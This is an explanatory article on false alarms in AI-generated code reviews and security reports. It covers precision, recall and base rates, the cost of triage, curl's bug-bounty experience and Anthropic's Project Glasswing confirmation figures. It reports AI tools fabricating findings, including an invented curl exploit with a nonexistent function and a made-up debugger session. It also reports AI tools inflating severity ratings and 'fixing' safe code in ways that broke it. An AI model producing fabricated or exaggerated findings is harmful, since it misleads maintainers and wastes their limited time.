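# False alarms in AI-generated reviews and audits: precision, recall and the cost of checking

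## What counts as a false alarm, and what checking one costs

A false alarm is a warning about a problem that does not exist. For decades, tools that scan code for bugs or monitor computer networks for break-ins have raised far more warnings than there were bugs or break-ins to find. Large language models now review proposed code changes, search for security flaws, check scientific papers and audit other AI models, and they produce a fluent write-up of each suspected problem for very little money. A person still has to check whether the write-up is right, which costs much more. How much of that person's effort is wasted depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse, and some companies that sell review tools do confuse them.

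### The terms

A finding is one claim by a reviewer, human or AI, that something specific is wrong, for instance that a function writes past the end of its buffer. While nobody has checked it, it is a candidate. Triage means checking it, judging how serious it is and deciding what to do about it. A finding that proves correct is a true positive, and one that proves wrong is a false positive, the formal name for a false alarm. A real problem that the reviewer passes over is a false negative, and a sound item that it rightly leaves alone is a true negative. With TP, FP, FN and TN standing for the number of each, the standard measures are:

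- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of findings that are correct;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real problems present that the reviewer finds;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of sound items that the reviewer flags;
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of examined items that really have the problem;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low.

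Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not on the list because it gives little information when most cases belong to one class. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, asked language models to sort 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws, into valid and invalid. On the held-out test reports, GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 82% but recognised only 28% of the invalid ones. About 86% of the reports were valid, so accepting every report would have given a higher accuracy.

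The term "false positive rate" causes the most trouble. Sood's *What Level of False Positives Is Acceptable in AI Code Review*, written for the vendor CodeAnt AI, defines it as one minus precision and later gives the textbook formula, FP / (FP + TN), as if the two were interchangeable. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), from the security company Semgrep, makes a similar mistake. Semgrep ran two AI coding agents over 11 open-source web applications and checked all 445 findings by hand. Of Claude Code's 330 findings, 46 were real, which Semgrep reported as a 14% "true positive rate" and an 86% "false positive rate". But a true positive rate is recall, which depends on how many vulnerabilities were missed, and Semgrep said it could not measure misses on real applications. The 14% is precision, and the 86% is the false discovery rate, which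 another vendor's guide, Future AGI's *AI Code Review Tools*, correctly explains is the share of findings that are wrong.

One minus precision divides the false alarms by everything the reviewer flagged, while the false positive rate divides them by everything that was sound, and in most code the sound part is very large. A tool whose product page claims a "5% false positive rate" could therefore be wrong in one comment out of twenty, or in six out of seven.

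### Why precision collapses when flaws are rare

The second of those cases takes a short derivation. Suppose a reviewer examines N items with base rate b, and works with recall r and false positive rate f. There are bN flawed items, of which it finds rbN. There are (1 − b)N sound items, of which it flags f(1 − b)N. Precision is the true findings over all findings, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

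This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 functions are flawed, and a reviewer has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It finds 80 of the 100 flawed functions and flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. The person doing triage receives 575 findings, of which 13.9% are correct. That happens to be Claude Code's precision in Semgrep's test. A reviewer can therefore have precision this low while flagging only 5% of sound code, though the match doesn't establish Claude Code's actual false positive rate.

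| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | True findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 100 | 495 | 16.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.81% | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 4,000 | 250 | 94.1% |

If flaws are ten times rarer, the same reviewer produces about 62 false findings for each true one. Perfect recall would barely improve this ratio, but a lower false positive rate would. For half the findings to be correct at a 1% base rate, the reviewer can flag only 80 of the 9,900 sound functions, or about 0.8%, to match the 80 flawed ones it catches. At a 0.1% base rate, the limit is 0.08%. As a project fixes its flaws, the reviewer's precision therefore falls, even though the reviewer has not changed.

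The last row matters for interpreting benchmarks. Fluid Attacks, a security vendor, tested AI tools on 200 code snippets, 100 with a real vulnerability and 100 decoys. The example reviewer would have a precision of 94% on a set with that mix. Decoys are harder to classify correctly than ordinary code, so the false positive rate may well be lower outside the test, but it would have to be far lower to offset a drop in the base rate from one in two to one in a hundred or a thousand.

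The argument came into computer security through intrusion detection, the automatic search of system logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson claimed that the false alarm rate limits such systems, rather than their ability to spot attacks. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real, and Axelsson remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He based this remark on studies of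 operators in power stations and paper mills, as he had no experiments on security staff. He also said that the probabilities were his own assumptions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them and applies to any search for something rare.

The false positive rate depends on what one counts as an item. If the 10,000 functions in the example contain 300,000 lines and one counts lines instead, the same 495 false alarms give a rate of roughly 0.17%. Axelsson had to assume a unit, counting ten records as one event, and Future AGI argues that nobody can count the true negatives in a pull request (a proposed code change) at all. Precision avoids this problem because it is calculated only from the findings. It is the better figure to ask a vendor for, as long as the test resembles the code on which the tool will run.

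### The threshold, and the flaws nobody has counted

A reviewer that assigns a confidence level to each candidate finding can report only those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold removes false findings, but also some true ones. If a reviewer flags everything, its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate. A reviewer that flags nothing makes only one kind of error, missed flaws, which go unnoticed. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the example reviewer's recall to 50% and its false positive rate to 0.5%. It now reports 50 true findings and about 50 false ones. The total falls from 575 to about 100, and about half are correct, but the reviewer misses 30 real flaws that it reported before.

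F1 is a poor guide to whether that was a good trade, because it treats precision and recall as equally important. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), which defines the terms correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 with a carefully tuned prompt had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 12.6%, for an F1 of 21.4%. The noisy reviewer in the worked example has a precision of 13.9% and a recall of 80%, for an F1 of 23.7%. These scores come from different test sets, so they shouldn't be used to rank the two reviewers, but they show how little F1 reflects the burden of checking. The F1 scores are nearly the same, yet Claude produces about two false alarms for every five true findings, and the noisy reviewer produces about thirty-one.

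Recall is even harder to measure than precision because its denominator includes flaws nobody has found. A team can measure precision by checking what the tool reported, but to measure recall it must also know every flaw the tool missed. To deal with this, testers plant flaws, use old code whose flaws have since been discovered, or pool findings. Endor Labs, another vendor, pooled the true positives from every tool in its comparison, added flaws found by manual review, and scored each tool only on flaws in the languages and projects that tool supports. Pooling leaves out any flaw that every tool and reviewer missed, so the resulting recall is best read as an upper estimate.

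Disagreement between tools gives a rough hint of what they miss. *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, by the security company Contrast Security, describes a test of three AI scanners on one 50,000-line application. The scanners produced 59 distinct findings, and only three of the 59 were reported by all of them. The company takes this as a sign that each scanner misses a lot, though the scanners would also disagree if each raised different false alarms. Better evidence is that the simplest scanner missed the two clearest real flaws in the set, both failures to check a user's permissions. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical runs on one application returned 3, 6 and 11 findings, so even a single tool's recall varies widely between runs.

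Measuring precision has some of the same trouble, because a finding counts as true or false only once somebody has ruled on it. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs to open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers accepted 37. That is 70% of the reports submitted and 95% of the 39 on which the maintainers had reached a definite verdict, and a vendor could advertise either figure. Such verdicts are also somewhat inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues compared near-identical reports on HackerOne and found that reporters with a high reputation got more favourable decisions.

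### When a finding is worth sending

Where to set the threshold is a question about costs. Let V be the value of a correct finding to the person who receives it, C the cost of checking any finding, and H the further harm that a false one does beyond the time spent on it. If p is the chance that the finding is right, it is worth sending when

p × V > C + (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > (C + H) / (V + H). With a check at $36 and a correct finding worth $1,000, and no further harm, anything with more than a 3.6% chance of being right should go out. Add $200 of harm per false alarm and the bar rises to nearly 20%. That harm can be quite concrete: in Semgrep's 2025 test the AI sometimes "repaired" safe code in a way that broke it. It can also be a reader who pays less attention to the next warning.

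*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two mistakes in responding to a detector's signals. Acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

The checking cost per true finding is the cost of one check divided by precision. If a reader checks n findings at cost C each, and a share p are correct, the reader spends nC to get np true findings, or C / p for each. At $36 a check, checking the findings of the reviewer in the worked example costs $259 per real flaw. The figure is about $2,280 at the lower base rate and $72 at 50% precision.

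The lenient setting found 30 more real flaws than the strict one, but it also raised about 445 more false alarms. Checking these extra findings cost around $570 per real flaw, more than twice the average across all findings. A team tuning its reviewer should therefore compare V with the cost per real flaw among the last findings it lets in, rather than with the average.

The rule also depends on the sender caring how much work it takes to check the finding. Someone who submits AI-written reports in the hope of a reward pays to generate them but doesn't do the triage, so they have reason to submit a report even when p is very small.

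### The price of one check

Estimates of C vary widely. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied warnings from a conventional code scanner at the Chinese company Tencent. Developers there spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and 105 of the 433 warnings in the dataset were real bugs. At that precision of 24%, each real bug took 41 to 82 minutes of checking to find. Security reports from outside take longer. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of his security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

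A language model can do a first check for far less. Du and colleagues measured costs of $0.0011 to $0.12 per warning, and the software company Elastic says its automated triage costs roughly $2 per security report. Elastic's system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports whose outcome was known. A human still makes the final decision on every report, so the saving depends on how much human time the first check removes.

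The best-known sum on the subject comes from a vendor. In a talk on 6 October 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quoted Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and left $128,000 of labour behind it. The figures go back to the company's blog post, whose author is its chief information security officer, David Lindner. Contrast ran a simple scan with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 over an application of 1.8 million lines and got 3,560 findings. It assumed 30 minutes of triage for each and an engineer at $72 an hour:

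3,560 × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160

That is 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and about 400 times the price of the scan.

Contrast sells a rival approach, which watches applications as they run, so it benefits from a high figure. The half hour is its estimate, not a measurement. The company also concedes that it treated every finding as worth triaging, when many are not; checking only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000. The bigger problem is that Contrast gives no precision for this scan. It says that the vast majority of the findings were noise, but if even 10% had been real, the $128,000 would have paid to confirm 356 flaws at $360 each, which many companies would consider cheap. The example shows that checking costs far more than scanning, but not that the checking was a waste.

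Semgrep, on the other hand, understates the cost when it advertises $0.62 per true positive, because that figure covers only the scan. At Semgrep's stated precision of 69.4% and Contrast's figure of $36 per check, human checking would add about $52 per true positive.

### When the queue stops clearing

Cost per finding doesn't account for time. Suppose a reports arrive each week, each takes t hours to check, and the team has h hours a week for checking. The team can check h/t reports a week, so if a is greater than h/t, the backlog grows by a − h/t reports every week.

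Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day in May 2026. At seven reports a week, a hypothetical team of seven volunteers with five hours each would have 35 hours to check them. If each report took four hours, the team would need 28 hours and would keep up. At six hours per report, it would need 42, and slightly more than one report a week would go unchecked, or about 60 a year. Both checking times are well within the range Stenberg described.

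A burst of reports can create a backlog even when the average load is manageable. Curl received 18 reports within 24 hours that same month, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. At four hours each, those reports would take 72 hours to check, and the imaginary team, with seven hours to spare each week, would need about ten weeks to clear them. The real team had assessed most of them within days, so it evidently found more hours than the example allows.

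The condition does not include precision. Correct reports take up hours just as false ones do, and often need more of them. Stenberg notes that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. Even a reviewer that made no mistakes could produce more reports than people have time to check.

### Five ways a finding can fail its reader

It helps to separate wrong findings from unhelpful ones. A finding can be false, true but harmless, a duplicate, rated more severe than it is, or not actionable.

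Contrast describes a plainly false alarm, a "critical" warning that attackers could slip commands into a database query, when the code already used the standard protection against this. Harmless findings are less clear-cut. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, recorded that curl received seven security reports in one week of April 2026 and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Others tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports that a project accepts as real vulnerabilities, was therefore one in seven that week, though he called the quality of the reports high. Confirmed rate and precision are different measures, and curl's published series tracks the confirmed rate. It fell below 5% before recovering to about 16% by April 2026.

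Duplicates are correct findings that repeat something already known or reported. They become more common when several people run the same tools on the same code, and each one takes time to check without adding new information. Overrated findings describe something real but exaggerate the danger. Contrast's scanners gave top severity ratings to code that no user input could reach, and scored identical patterns differently within one scan. Such ratings make it less reliable to start with the findings marked most severe.

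A finding is not actionable when the recipient can do nothing with it, for example because the fault is in someone else's software or the report gives no working way to reproduce it. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (the steps or test code meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers.

Some findings fit more than one of these groups. Another of Contrast's "critical" findings was about a database query that the program assembled from pieces of text, which is normally risky, but here every piece was a fixed constant. The finding was false as a claim that attackers could exploit the query, but true and harmless as a remark on style. Published precision figures depend on how testers classify such cases, so the same findings can yield quite different figures. Semgrep counted suggestions to harden already safe code as false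 positives. Future AGI advises against counting correct but unneeded comments as false, while Sood counts as false anything "too noisy to act on".

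## Security inboxes: curl, the Linux kernel and the bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to anyone who reports a real security flaw. Curl ran one from April 2019 to January 2026, and its inbox is the best public record of how AI-written reports affect the people who receive them. Stenberg has posted running totals for years, and the project tries to publish every report, including the wrong ones, once it has dealt with it. He estimates that curl runs in some 30 billion places, including phones, cars and servers, so his team can't ignore the reports. Nearly all the vulnerabilities claimed in 2025 turned out not to be vulnerabilities, but in 2026 most reports described something real, and the team found that harder to cope with.

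### Paying for flaws, 2019 to 2025

HackerOne hosted curl's bug bounty programme, and the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source projects, supplied the money. The reward was $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference.

Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* counts 520 reports to the project over six years. Of these, 78 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities, and another 104 (20%) were of some use because they described bugs that posed no security risk. The remaining 338 (65%) were of no use. The team marked 11 of them as "AI slop", meaning machine-written reports with invented or worthless content, and rejected the other 327 for various reasons. Stenberg still considered the bounty a success. Bug bounties open to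 anyone attract many bad reports even without AI.

The curl bug bounty paid a little over $100,000 in total for 87 vulnerabilities, Stenberg (2026) reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. That is about $1,150 each, which is cheap, but it excludes the time spent checking reports. His earlier estimate implies that each report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time. At that rate, the team would spend 10 to 80 hours per real vulnerability if 15% of reports were confirmed, and 30 to 240 hours if 5% were.

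The rate did fall. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and that about 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most of the decline came from reports that the team could not identify as machine-made, because excluding the slop raises the rate only to about 6% (5 of the remaining 80 reports in every hundred). Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who sent those reports, and that they hid it better.

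He said another possible reason was that the first five years of the bounty had used up the easy finds and so lowered the base rate. That may be true of flaws a person could find in an afternoon, but curl was not running out of flaws. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had brought in over nearly seven years.

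### An invented report

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a proof of concept (code meant to trigger the flaw), a description of the test environment and a session from the debugger GDB, apparently recorded as the program crashed.

The function blamed in the report does not exist in curl, and the crash does not happen. The debugger session was also made up, including the processor register values. Stenberg now uses the report as an example in his talks and admits that he wasted far too much time on it.

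If a report cites a function that does not exist, anyone can check that in a minute. A crash that cannot be reproduced is harder to interpret, because the reporter may have used a different version, compiler or setting, and a careful reader tries some of those before calling the report false. The more supporting detail a report contains, the more there is to rule out. Such detail used to be a fair sign that the reporter had done the work, because it took a person effort to produce, but a language model can generate it with almost no effort.

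Brockmeier lists several signs of AI-written reports from the talk: an apology in the opening line, flawless English, capitalised titles, bullet points under every paragraph, and far too much text. When the team asked a question, the reporter often pasted it into a chatbot and sent back the answer. In 2025, signs that an AI had written a report usually meant that it was wrong. By late 2026, they no longer helped maintainers pick out false reports. Stenberg could still recognise AI writing easily, but every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months showed it, and most of them were accurate.

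### What curl tried first

Before it ended the bounty, the curl team tried to discourage unchecked reports. It added a box to the submission form asking whether reporters had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. The team banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, which only bothers people who have a reputation to lose. Public shaming helped a little. These measures had real consequences only for regular users who cared about their reputation, and those users were the least likely to submit an unchecked report.

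curl repeatedly declined suggestions that it charge a fee to submit a report, perhaps with a refund if the report proved correct. Stenberg objected that handling international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work and that a fee would deter some people with genuine findings, but he did not rule out introducing one later.

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. The seven took a good while to deal with, and some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026) recorded in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. The year's total was already twenty. The project announced that it would stop paying bounties at the end of the month. In its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reproduces, it blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith.

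By then Stenberg objected to more than the invented reports. He had also come to feel that many reporters would argue at length that a small oddity was a critical vulnerability, but wouldn't write a fix for it.

### Off HackerOne and back

The project ended the rewards and, at the same time, moved its inbox from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. That makes the next few weeks hard to interpret.

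On 4 February, Stenberg thought that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Eight days later, fewer reports were arriving, though slop had already reached the new inbox, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. By late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the flood had largely stopped. He did not know whether this was due to the end of the bounty or the new address, which the worst offenders might not have found yet.

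He did know that moving to GitHub had been a mistake. Its reporting system emailed the full text of each confidential report. The team could not publish a rejected report clearly marked as invalid or label one as slop, and it could not discuss a reporter's conduct without the reporter seeing the discussion. GitHub had built the system for reports that lead to an advisory (a public notice describing a vulnerability and its fix), but most of curl's reports did not lead to one. The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March 2026 and still paid no rewards.

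### AI findings that curl welcomed

While the slop was at its worst, curl was also receiving good reports from AI systems. In August 2025 a Google team called Big Sleep sent the first accurate AI-assisted security report that curl had received, as far as Stenberg could tell. In September a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, most of them found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle then sent findings from its system. More lists followed, and by mid-October the curl team had worked through 809 issues.

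About 15% of the 809 findings led to fixes, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That is around 120, leaving nearly 700 that did not. That 15% includes any problem worth fixing, whereas the bounty's 15% counted only vulnerabilities. Stenberg was delighted despite the low yield, writing that few of the findings were plainly false and that even those he dismissed often taught him something.

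One reason must be how little time they took to check. Stenberg and another maintainer, Stefan Eissing, did most of the work on Rogers's first list in a couple of days. Even if both had worked twelve hours a day for two days, they would have spent less than fifteen minutes per finding, compared with 1.5 to 12 hours for a report from HackerOne. Each item on the list was only a note that a piece of code looked wrong. Nobody was insisting that it was critical, waiting for a reward or ready to dispute the verdict. How long a finding takes to check depends a good deal on what its sender claims and wants.

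### Good reports at a record rate

In April, after curl had returned to HackerOne, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share confirmed had returned to 15 or 16%. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
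|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 in total | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | – | about 20% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 a week | 15–16% | about 43% | almost none |

The 43% comes from Stenberg's later summary of the year, so the last row combines slightly different months. It still clearly shows that the share of reports pointing to something that needed fixing rose, from 35% in the bounty's first six years to nearly 60% in 2026. The confirmed rate only returned to its old level.

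More of the team's work now came after it had checked a report. When it received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, it had a new vulnerability to deal with roughly every ten weeks. At seven a week and 15%, it had one every week. A false report needs no further work once somebody has shown that it is false, but for a real one the team has to write a patch, work out which version introduced the flaw, judge its severity, write a detailed advisory and keep the reporter informed. Stenberg said he was already working 50 hours a week, and in May he wrote that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours.

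According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, thirteen vulnerabilities were pending for the next release in early June, and eighteen a week later. A security engineer at Trail of Bits had also just sent in a list of 22 further issues after looking at the code for one week. Mythos, the Anthropic model that drew much attention in April, had found a single minor vulnerability.

The curl team then accepted no vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing features and tidying the documentation, according to Stenberg (2026). The first new report arrived 30 minutes after the inbox reopened in August (Stenberg, 2026). The team had to pause its assessments again shortly before the next release, as Stenberg (2026) mentioned in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. The October release was due to fix 22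 vulnerabilities, including only the third that curl had rated high severity since 2021.

Nearly all the others were minor. An AI system can keep trying combinations of curl's options until the program does something unexpected, but many of the combinations it finds are ones no real user would choose. Stenberg said in his October talk that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security.

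Curl's maintainers wanted to dismiss the whole lowest category but couldn't, because of how published vulnerabilities are numbered in the international CVE catalogue. If a project refuses to number a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal and have somebody else do it. The project has instead begun to set a higher bar for calling a flaw a vulnerability. When Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, curl accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg warned readers to take the stricter rule into account. A confirmed rate depends on the receiver's standards as well as the sender's accuracy, so curl's rate could fall without the reports getting worse.

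### When everyone runs the same tools

Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media whether they had noticed the same change as curl, and people from 27 other projects said they had. The projects included the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, Django, Wireshark and git. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who hadn't seen the change had little reason to answer. But these projects differ greatly in size, age and how they handle reports, and curl's decisions could not have affected them.

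The Linux kernel's main problem was duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained that they had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable.

When many people scan a project with the same tool, the extra scans mostly produce duplicate reports of easily found flaws and only occasionally something new. Suppose ten people each run a scan that has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw. On average, five of them will report it. All five reports are correct, so precision is 100%, but four are duplicates. If a hundred people run the tool, about fifty will report the flaw, and about 49 of those reports will be duplicates. A flaw that each scan has only a 1% chance of finding will be reported once on average by those hundred people, and there is a 37% chance that nobody will report it.

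Duplicate reports also take longer to recognise than they used to. AI reports run to hundreds of lines, and two of them may describe the same mistake in different words or trace it from different places in the code. Reporters can't check for duplicates themselves, because security lists are private and outsiders can't see what has already been submitted. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers feed them to their models and look for similar mistakes nearby, which leads to more overlapping reports.

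Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, the encryption library used for much of the web's secure traffic, rose from about 9 a month to about 70. That nearly eightfold increase is steeper than curl's.

The load also reaches GitHub's Advisory Database, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities that developers use to check whether they depend on unsafe software. GitHub staff review entries before publishing them as checked. In May 2026 they published a record 1,560 reviewed advisories and still fell behind. These entries describe flaws that somebody has already accepted as real, so a better filter against false reports would not have helped much. Large vendors were also fixing more flaws. In his October slides, Stenberg noted that one spring release of Chrome fixed 127 security flaws, where about 30 had been usual, and that Apple fixed at least 52, up from about 20.

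### New rules, and whom they turn away

The teams that receive security reports have responded by changing which ones they accept. Each new rule stops some bad reports and some good ones, and the good ones are hard to count because unsent reports aren't recorded.

GitHub now requires reports to include a working proof of concept. This moves some of the work of checking back to the sender, and it works well against invented reports, provided that somebody runs the code. The false HTTP/3 report included a proof of concept that looked fine when read. The rule doesn't filter out duplicates, since every copy can include a working demonstration, or harmless bugs, since making a program misbehave doesn't show that an attacker gains anything. A proof of concept is also becoming a weaker test of effort. Stenberg says that building a reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work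 and now takes a prompt or two.

A strict rule requiring a working proof of concept would exclude reports from people who can see a flaw but can't trigger it. In September 2025, Rogers reported a mistake in curl's code for an old login method. No attack was possible, because the code was broken in another way and never reached the flaw. No proof of concept could have worked, so the rule would have excluded a report that led curl to remove the whole feature. The rule would also work against a strength of AI analysers, which can read code written for machines and configurations that the reporter can't run. Curl supports more than a hundred operating systems. Stenberg thinks the tools found so much in 2025 partly because hardly any other analyser had ever looked at the code for such systems and configurations.

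Other recipients of bug reports have also stopped paying for them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had financed curl's rewards, paused in March 2026, and Google suspended its reward programme for open-source software from 1 October. Stopping payment deters both people who submit guesses in the hope of a payout and skilled independent researchers who live on rewards. Stenberg foresaw the loss of those researchers in July 2025 and thought curl might have to accept it.

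Curl now receives more real findings than it did when it paid bounties, though not necessarily from the same people. Aisle has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group. A company that sells AI security analysis gains publicity from every flaw it finds in famous software, with or without a bounty. Somebody working alone on less famous software gains much less. A little-known project may therefore lose more than curl did by dropping its bounty.

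Closing the inbox for curl's July break made careful reporters wait along with careless ones. Users also had to wait, but attackers with the same tools did not. The break seems to have done little harm. Stenberg ignored one report that reached him by private email, no emergency followed, and paying customers kept their support throughout. In August he cautioned that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The other security teams he belongs to took no break, and reports kept flooding in through July.

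Curl's latest rule, in force since 26 October 2026, instead requires reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity in the public bug tracker, and only more serious ones stay private. Anyone can now help to assess a report or write the fix, and would-be reporters can check whether someone has already reported the same flaw. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers have slightly longer to study each flaw before the fix ships. He is less worried that someone will post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because he has hardly ever known a researcher to understate a finding. The tendency to exaggerate, which was a nuisance in the bounty years, now makes the public tracker a bit safer. Secrecy also protects users less than it once did when several people can independently find the same flaw with the same tool.

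### Bad tools or bad incentives

People have offered two explanations for the 2025 flood of AI-generated reports. One is that language models were not yet good enough and people believed their output. The other is that bounties paid people to send in unchecked output, and better models would only have given them more to send. Curl acted on the second explanation when it stopped paying bounties.

The money plausibly encouraged bad reports. A top reward of $10,000 explains why so many people claimed their findings were critical, and submitting a report could be profitable even if it was unlikely to earn a reward. If one report in a hundred earned just the $500 minimum, each would be worth $5 on average, which is plenty for a few minutes with a chatbot.

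A bounty alone is not enough to cause a flood of poor reports, however. HackerOne compared curl with similar open-source programmes over the year before curl's bounty ended. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid, but their volume stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg, who reported this, had no firm explanation for the difference. A flood can also come without a bounty. According to Brockmeier, an audience member at Stenberg's FOSDEM talk said that such reports had increased by 600% at a project that had never offered one. This is a single remark with no starting figure, but slop also followed curl to GitHub, where it paid nothing for reports. Many senders also seemed sincere. They had asked a chatbot for a security problem and thought they were helping by reporting what it gave them.

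The closest thing to an experiment is curl's return to HackerOne in March 2026, still without a bounty. The volume of reports doubled, when it should have stayed low if money had been driving it. The slop did not return, which could be explained either by the end of the bounty or by better AI tools. But other maintainers in Stenberg's poll described the same improvement in the same months, and their projects had not all just cancelled a bounty. They included Ruby, after a year in which HackerOne's figures had shown no rise in its reports. The most likely common cause is that the tools improved.

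Good tools already existed in 2025. Rogers and Fort were using purpose-built systems to find real bugs in curl in the same weeks that other people were reporting bugs that didn't exist. They also knew enough about security to judge the output, while the average reporter had a general chatbot and couldn't tell whether its answer was true. By the following spring, someone with little skill could apparently get a mostly correct report without checking it.

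On this reading, so many reports were false because the models were weak, and curl's bounty made the problem worse but didn't cause it. Incentives still explain much of what has happened since. Stenberg points out in his October slides that the flood affects only curl's vulnerability reports, not its ordinary bug tracker or its pull requests. Automated tests can explain why the pull requests are unaffected, because about 200 checks run on each one before a person needs to look at it. They don't explain why the bug tracker is unaffected too, since the AI tools find far more bugs than vulnerabilities and anyone could file those bugs there. But a vulnerability can earn its finder a CVE number and public credit, which an ordinary bug can't, so people have good reason to present bugs as vulnerabilities even when no money is on offer.

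## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: how many of the reported flaws were real

Most people who send AI-written security reports leave the checking to the recipient. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, engaged security firms to check some of its models' findings before any maintainer saw them, and it publishes counts of how many were confirmed. By 2 November the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of those. Curl's confirmed rate that spring was 15 or 16%, but the two figures measure different things.

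Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Google, Microsoft and Cisco, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its public counts of flaws come from those scans.

### From candidate to patch

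Each open-source finding begins as a candidate. If Anthropic passes it on for triage, one of six outside firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers normally get 90 days before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers, many of whom asked for everything the model found.

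Most of the figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's dashboard (2026), updated on 2 November, covers every severity, so the 90.6% in the May update and the 94.2% on the dashboard describe different sets of findings. For a fairer comparison, the middle column below gives the May counts for all severities. Most of these counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which draws on work by Echo, a software supply chain company.

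| Stage | May, high or critical | May, all severities | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | – | – |
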